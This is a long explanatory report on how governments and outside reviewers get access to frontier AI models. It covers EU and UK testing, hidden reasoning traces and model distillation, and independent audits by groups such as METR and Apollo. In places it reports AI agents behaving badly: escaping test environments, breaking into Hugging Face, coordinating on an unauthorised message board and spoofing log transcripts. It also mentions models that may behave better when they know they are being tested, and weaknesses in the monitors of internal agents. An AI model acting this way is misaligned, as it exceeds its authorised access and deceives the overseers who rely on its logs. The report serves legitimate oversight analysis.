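On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about cases in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some of them from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that a formal investigation was possible. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know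 what their models were doing. Even an honest reply might therefore be incomplete, which is a good argument for testing the models directly.

The AI Office may find that hard to do well. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe can also argue that the Act doesn't cover it, and this could plausibly apply to a model reserved for American organisations. A conflict with American law would be worse. If Washington issued another order like the one in June, Anthropic could not give the Commission a model without violating the order. The EU could fine the company but still wouldn't have the model.

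### Who has the newest version

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations it had vetted. The *Financial Times* reported that Britain's institute had not been able to test it before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

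On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the Commission's spokesman added that ENISA would not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA had access to Astra within about a week of its release by OpenAI on 3 September. This comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because Astra was already released when ENISA got it. But OpenAI had offered access in May without months of lobbying, and its openness to the EU had not obviously harmed it.

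British officials worried that the exclusion would become permanent. Some suspected that Washington had asked for it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the *Financial Times*. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent review of what would happen if Britain lost access to the best models.

The suspicion became more plausible later in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain did. The institute published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Neither proves that Washington was behind the decision on that version. Anthropic declined to explain the decision, though it had said at the launch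 that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

Britain seems to have recovered at least some of its position. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon and did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was also being tested. He said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

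EU leaders concluded more broadly from the June shutdown that Europe should depend less on American AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reported that they had put the subject on the agenda of a summit in Dublin on 13 November and invited the head of Mistral, the leading European developer. A strong European model would keep working if Washington cut off access to American ones, and building one would also train people who could test foreign models. But it wouldn't show Europe what American or Chinese models can do, and attackers will use whichever model suits them best. Even a self-sufficient Europe would need access to foreign models, or agreements with the governments that control them.

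At a meeting on 1 December, several ministers called for more international cooperation on AI safety, and Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to push for an international agreement. Hungary had also proposed a legal requirement for independent evaluators to be present in the leading laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

### What each kind of access can show

The four kinds of access below differ greatly in what they let a government conclude and in what they put at risk. Officials often speak only of whether a government has access, without saying which kind.

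| Kind of access | What a government can conclude | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing from the developer | What the developer claims and how it supports the claim | Very little, if the developer chooses its words carefully |
| Another agency's published results | Roughly what one version could do, if the reader trusts the agency | The general level of ability |
| Supervised testing, in which the agency sends tasks to a model on the developer's computers | How the supplied version handles the agency's own tests | Harmful outputs, a login that others might misuse, and the agency's tests, which the developer can record |
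| Testing on the agency's premises, with a copy of the model on its own computers | The same, plus how the model behaves in secret tests or after someone removes its safeguards | The weights, if an insider or intruder copies them |

A briefing can help a government decide what to ask, but it can't settle a dispute with the developer. Published results are much more useful. Every government in Europe could learn from the British assessment that Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network, and none of them had to protect the model. But a German official could not learn from it whether the model could break into a German power company.

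Supervised testing can answer that kind of question, but it gives the government secrets to protect as well. If ENISA tests copies of real European systems on Anthropic's computers, any weaknesses it finds may end up in an American company's records. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which is sensible for catching criminals, but a foreign agency would want different terms. Anthropic could also supply a weaker version of the model or leave some safeguards on. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said exactly which configuration ENISA is using, so even a reassuring result would be hard to interpret.

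If the agency runs a copy on its own premises, the developer can't watch the tests. But this is by far the most dangerous arrangement, because an operator can cancel a stolen login but can't recover stolen weights. Nothing published suggests that Britain or ENISA has received its own copy of Mythos to run.

The number of testers matters less than how well each protects the model. As an invented example, suppose 100 organisations have access and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Adding one more such organisation raises it to about 64 per cent, and adding one from each of the EU's 27 member states raises it to 72 per cent. Adding only a single careless agency with a 20 per cent chance of a leak would raise it from 63 to 71 per cent.

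More than 100 American institutions have reportedly been cleared for Mythos 5, so the risk of leaks is a poor reason to refuse one well-protected foreign agency. It is a better reason to refuse 27 national agencies of uneven quality, and to require ENISA to agree to security terms before it gets access. One strong agency could run supervised tests and share detailed results privately with the other governments. Those governments would have to trust the agency and accept its choice of tests, but most of them have already had to do that with the British results.

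## Hidden reasoning traces and the copying of models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes at length about a problem before it answers, and hid this writing from users. Researchers call the writing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It contains calculations, false starts and corrections, and for a hard problem it can fill many pages. Someone checking the model can search the trace for signs that it guessed an answer or tried to mislead the user, but a competitor can also use the trace to train its own model.

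OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why the company hid the reasoning traces from users. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the traces, for example for attempts to manipulate users. Monitoring would work only if the model wrote freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to keep its traces in line with company policy. It also did not want to show users the unfiltered text, and it listed "competitive advantage" among its considerations. It acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages and offered users a model-written summary.

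The argument about monitoring has some force as a reason to keep traces from the public. If customers could read every trace, an embarrassing one might become a news story, and the company would have a reason to train the model to write more presentable traces, which would be worse evidence. This concern hardly applies to a few evaluators who have promised confidentiality. Customers also pay for the hidden text, which the software developer Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

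Other leading American developers now do much the same. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that the commercial interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show the final answer and at most a short summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude returns a reference code instead of the raw trace, and Anthropic's servers use the code to retrieve the trace later in the conversation. R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows its full traces, so researchers who study copying often use it.

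### Why traces teach more than answers

To distil a model, a copier first collects questions, often many thousands of problems in mathematics or programming. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It then fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, on those replies. For each token in a reply, the training software adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce that token after the ones before it. Finally, the copier tests the student on new questions and decides what else to send to the teacher.

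For a question x, trace t and answer y, training a student model on both the trace and the answer lowers −log p(t, y | x), where p is the probability that the student writes that text when given the question. Training on the answer alone lowers −log p(y | x), so the student must learn to get from the question to the answer without the steps in between.

Suppose a shop takes 20 per cent off a coat and then another 10 per cent off the reduced price. The total discount is 28 per cent, but a student model has little to learn from that number alone. In a trace, the teacher model might first add the discounts to get 30, correct this because the second discount applies to a smaller price, and then multiply 0.8 by 0.9 to get 0.72, a discount of 28 per cent. This gives the student practice in a method that works for any pair of discounts, and in catching a common mistake. Real traces are far longer,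 with R1's averaging about 6,100 tokens in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

Those experiments measured how much each part of a reply helps someone copy a model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on R1's replies to 10,000 questions. In one version, they also had a separate model, trained on the traces of a much weaker model than R1, write a plausible trace to fit each question, summary and answer. The table gives the fine-tuned model's scores on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry.

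| What the student trained on | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 21.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 |
| Reconstructed traces and answers | 71.8 | 36.3 |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 |

Training on full traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by about 15 points, while training on answers alone lowered it. Reconstructed traces gave about half of that gain, although the copier never saw R1's reasoning. A second student, based on Meta's Llama, scored about the same on JEEBench with reconstructed traces (24.2 per cent) as with real ones (23.8). The MATH500 scores are less informative, because Qwen's makers seem to have already optimised the model for that test. In programming, even real traces helped Qwen only a little and made Llama worse.

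The researchers then tried GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that does hide its traces. Ten thousand replies cost them $173. Qwen scored 31.6 per cent on JEEBench when trained on traces reconstructed with the weak model, and 43.7 per cent when trained on traces reconstructed with R1. But it had also scored 43.7 per cent when trained on R1's own traces, without GPT-5.4 mini's replies. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to matter most when the teacher is much stronger than any model whose traces the copier can read. A company trying to copy the best frontier models would be in that position, but neither teacher in the study was among those models.

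Training on traces also helps with practical tasks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model that learned to operate websites completed 41.5 per cent of its tasks after training with full traces and 33.6 per cent after training with none. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters lowered the score to 31.0 per cent, and cutting it off after 250 lowered it to 26.8 per cent. The student may have learned to stop partway through its reasoning. Developers now show summaries, which don't break off like this, so the truncation results are only loosely relevant to them.

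*TraceForge* (2026) pairs answers from newer closed models with synthetic reasoning traces that are meant to be useful for training, not to reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly. Such traces are good enough for copying a model, but they give verifiers no evidence of how the teacher reached its answer. Hiding the real traces therefore slows copiers down but deprives verifiers of this evidence entirely.

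### The accusations against Chinese companies

Real traces still seem valuable, judging by the trouble some companies have allegedly taken to get them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September report named seven companies.

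| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
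| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The largest of these figures is about 6,000 times the largest number of queries Zhang and colleagues used. But not every exchange produced training material. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research software, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

Anthropic has described its evidence without publishing most of it. It linked accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to requests, and matched some of that data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The September report adds that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude nearly 300,000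 times in ten days and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model. Outsiders can't check any of this without the logs, but publishing them would expose customers' data and show copiers how Anthropic caught them.

The American government supported the accusations on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names five of the seven companies Anthropic had accused, as well as StepFun. The agencies allege that the firms took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

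Some details in the advisory are odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain this. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

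China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In at least one reported example, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data, according to a claim cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But Moonshot gives that model away, so using it doesn't require a false account.

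Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond either. In June, Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, made the Chinese side's case in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), telling them that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

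Large-scale copying probably took place. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and the official replies mostly defend distillation as a practice, which doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The evidence on how much the copying helped is much weaker. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how good the models would have been without distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in emphasising the threat, and it also favours strict controls on chip exports.

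Copying is a danger for nonproliferation because a copied model may lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on those subjects, but it gives no figures, so this is hard to assess. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Restricting a model seems to protect it from this kind of copying, but it also keeps most independent testers away.

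### What outsiders can still check

A user can learn from a summary roughly how the model approached a problem, and can sometimes spot a bad assumption. Users can also see how many tokens the model used for reasoning, because developers charge for them. But a summary leaves out most of the trace, and the model that writes it is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the reasoning.

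*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared summaries with a small number of hidden traces from mathematics problems. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8, the model stated the answer before deriving it. A verifier would want to know this because the derivation may not be how the model found the answer. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, about the format of the answer, and contained no mathematics. Eighteen traces on one kind of problem can't establish how often summaries mislead, but they show that a summary can omit the substance of the reasoning without anyone intending it.

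A stronger objection is that the developer controls the summary, because it chooses the model that writes it and the instructions that model follows. If a trace showed a model cheating on a safety test, the developer could have the summary leave that out, and users would have no raw trace to check it against. They would be like inspectors who have to trust a detector that the warhead's owner built alone. A developer could attach a hash commitment of the raw trace to each summary, which would expose any later editing of the trace, but somebody outside the company would still have to read the trace to judge whether the summary was fair.

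Developers can let selected evaluators read hidden reasoning traces. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-5's traces when it evaluated that model for OpenAI in 2025. Such evaluators can check whether a good score came from sound reasoning, but the public has to trust their account. The risk of copying is small if the evaluators need only a few traces. If 1 per cent of traces contain a serious problem, an evaluator who reads 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whereas Zhang and colleagues used thousands of replies to train their student models. But if only one trace in 10,000 contains a problem, the evaluator needs about 30,000 for the same chance, which would also be more than enough for someone trying to copy the model. In either case, the developer must not choose the sample.

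OpenAI released several of o1's reasoning traces when it announced the model, and anyone could check them closely for errors. But OpenAI had picked the problems, so readers could not tell how typical the traces were.

A developer can also publish measurements of how informative its models' traces are. In one kind of test, a second model reads the traces and judges whether the first model used a hint the testers planted. OpenAI published tests of this general kind in December 2025. Outsiders can examine the method and compare scores across models, but they can't repeat the test on a closed model without its traces.

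Developers could also show users a rewritten trace that keeps the information but trains a student model badly. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) sets out to test this on students of several sizes. If this worked, users could follow the reasoning in much more detail than a summary allows, though they would still have to trust the developer to rewrite the trace honestly. Zhang and colleagues object that a copier can ignore the rewritten trace and reconstruct one from the answer.

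Some defences against copying could also make independent testing less reliable. The American agencies advise developers to alter their replies to suspected copiers, or to switch them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The warning signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A university group running thousands of automated test questions could easily show the same signs, and might publish scores for a weaker model without knowing it. Developers could exempt testers who register, but those testers would have to trust that they were getting the same model as everyone else.

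## Outside reviewers who see what the public does not

A developer that won't publish its evidence can show it to a few outsiders, who tell everyone else whether the public account is fair. Anthropic does this with its risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its main reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that read GPT-5's reasoning traces for OpenAI. Other readers have to rely on METR's word, and how much they can trust it depends on what METR saw and what it was free to say.

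### Redacted risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative, such as spoiling safety research or hiding flaws in code. Before publishing the report, Anthropic cut details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how one generation differs from the next. It marked each cut in the public text.

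METR read the full version. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers asked four things about the cuts:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of material it was
- whether the reasons it gave in public were the right ones
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

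METR found the cuts justified but asked Anthropic to summarise one group of them, because readers couldn't see why the company thought Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Readers of the final text learn that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). The estimate is still not public, and METR couldn't directly verify it.

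The review was most useful in catching a mistake by Anthropic that readers of the public version could hardly have known to ask about. METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI had wanted to avoid such pressure with o1 because it makes traces less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

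METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written replies, to check whether their answers matched. It had managed to interview only one person by the time it published, and it found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check on a company with thousands of employees, though the prospect of such interviews may discourage false answers.

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) corrected these labels slightly. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. METR thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text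 had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during this review, and some of its answers changed METR's view of the published evidence. The report cited SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model but slightly worried it about the company's other experiments, and METR was able to say so publicly.

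METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections to the reasoning. The model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result, and the main evidence that it lacked dangerous abilities was a survey of 16 employees. METR also relied partly on evidence that anyone could see, saying it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

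### Evidence left out altogether

A company can also withhold information without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The section making this argument had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the same staff survey, which it only summarised. METR saw some of this material, but acknowledges in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

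The outside review found a mistake in Anthropic's summary of the survey. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never answered the question directly.

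METR had a more serious complaint about the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR called the evidence in the report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

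Anthropic could have blocked this blunt verdict. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it checked both 2026 reviews before publication and had the right to veto them entirely. It didn't use the veto, and the only change METR reported was rewording one minor point about the scale of training. The veto was also weaker than it sounds, because METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the reports, so an unpublished review would have raised questions.

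METR gave companies more control over disclosure in another pilot, which assessed risks across several developers in February and March 2026. Any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a company with worse results dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise this information, and METR mentioned that they had done so only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

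### Six days at OpenAI

A review after an accident has to establish what happened, and the company involved usually holds nearly all the records. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own.) OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, work at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), while OpenAI released its own technical report. They did the work unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

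The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. Readers therefore know where to be careful, but they must rely on the investigators' judgement of what was important, and the investigators have agreed not to reveal what was removed.

OpenAI also influenced what counted as the incident. The report covers 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board that week. The wider dates let the investigators examine how the behaviour began, but a company that defines an incident can leave related problems out of it.

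The records were unreliable too. Seven per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed, according to noze. Reviewers therefore face a problem that bank auditors seldom do, because the AI agent under investigation may have altered the log even if its owner acted in good faith. Copies of the logs that agents can't reach would help, but the company has to set them up before anything goes wrong.

According to The Decoder, METR had already said that investigators doing a thorough investigation should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the test environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. A deeper study would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Three people could not have done most of this in six days, so the report is better evidence of what the agents did than of why their training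 led them to do it.

A separate exercise at OpenAI gave outsiders more time but less freedom to publish. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had.

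Keeping the details secret was reasonable, since they could have helped an agent or an intruder avoid the monitors. But hiding the existence of redactions is much harder to defend, because an attacker learns almost nothing from a marked gap. OpenAI reported that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The researchers hadn't verified the fixes, so the public again has to trust the company on that point.

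### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before customers see it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and nobody can learn that by querying the model.

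On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. Negotiations over the details were harder. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters found that both companies had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible.

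By December both companies had arrangements in place, on quite different terms. The main ones are below.

| Company and reviewer | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the access of the in-house risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
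| Anthropic: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic: Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial tests, at an early stage | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may have confidential evidence removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
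| OpenAI: Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Analysis of models during training | Some findings public, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI also signed agreements with two evaluators, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It can choose its own priorities within that run and test saved versions of the model. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

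These investigations are valuable but fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

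Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistaken remarks, but it also means that an employee who has bad news and no documents to support it can't get it into the report.

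OpenAI's terms are broader in at least one respect, since its assessors may receive source code, depending on the assessment, whereas Anthropic keeps model architecture from METR. But a reviewer with a fixed list of questions will mostly find the kinds of problems somebody already suspected. METR's team at Anthropic can also come across unsuspected problems by chance, because Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

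Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR can afford to use its own funds for now, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It is less clear who pays for OpenAI's four assessments.

### What the rules let a company withhold

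Almost all of this goes beyond what the law requires. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. They don't have to show the redacted text to a reviewer who could check whether the reason is true.

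New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it too relies mainly on what developers publish about themselves.

Developers voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, the AI Office gets the full report on a model, unless national security law forbids it, and the small team described earlier has to read it. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and can't find any.

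Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. That would remove one of the largest weaknesses of the present system, which is that a company can decide not to have a reviewer. The audits' value will depend largely on who qualifies as an auditor and how much of the findings the public sees.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A CNBC report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), notes that the terms of funding, access and reporting had not been settled. A company could satisfy the accord with either of the two very different arrangements above.

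Courts can sometimes compel more disclosure than any of these rules do. California sued OpenAI in November over what it counts as about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. A judge in such a case can order a company to hand over documents it would never have published, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" could mean a week of remote testing or a year inside the company. AVERI, an American nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI developers, proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels from 1 to 4 in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) so that outsiders can tell such audits apart.

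At level 1, auditors examine one system for a limited time. They have some non-public information but take much of what the company tells them on trust. AVERI considers this roughly the best existing practice and wants it to be the minimum for frontier developers. At level 2, auditors get much more access to internal documents, systems and staff, so they can check claims themselves and examine the company as well as the model. AVERI recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

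The upper two levels increasingly allow for the possibility that the company is lying. An auditor then needs ways to confirm that the logs the company selected and the model it supplied are complete and genuine. Level 4 calls for continuous verification that would withstand determined deception, making it strong enough to support an international treaty. Nobody has yet carried out an audit like that, and some of the tools it needs don't exist.

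On this scale, METR's reviews of the risk reports look like level 1, since METR worked mostly from documents that Anthropic gave it. The embedded team could reach level 2 if it uses its access well. OpenAI's assessments are harder to place because they examine a few subjects in depth and skip others. An auditor could therefore reach level 2 on one claim and have no basis for an opinion on another, so a single grade for the whole company would be misleading.

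### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Accenture has a further reason, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's equity or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a partnership to protect. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

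Suppose that 20 out of 100 risk reports reach an unsound conclusion. An independent reviewer objects to 70 per cent of the unsound reports and mistakenly to 10 per cent of the sound ones. It approves 72 sound reports and 6 unsound ones, so an approved report has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsound. A timid reviewer objects to only 20 per cent of the unsound reports and to none of the sound ones. It approves 80 sound reports and 16 unsound ones, so the chance is about 17 per cent, only slightly below the 20 per cent with no review.

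METR seems willing to criticize Anthropic publicly. It has said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that a survey result was inaccurate and that some tests were flawed, and Anthropic kept working with it. But METR agreed with the main conclusion of each of the three reviews described above. Those conclusions may well have been right. Outsiders will learn more about METR's independence when it thinks a model is too dangerous and the company disagrees.

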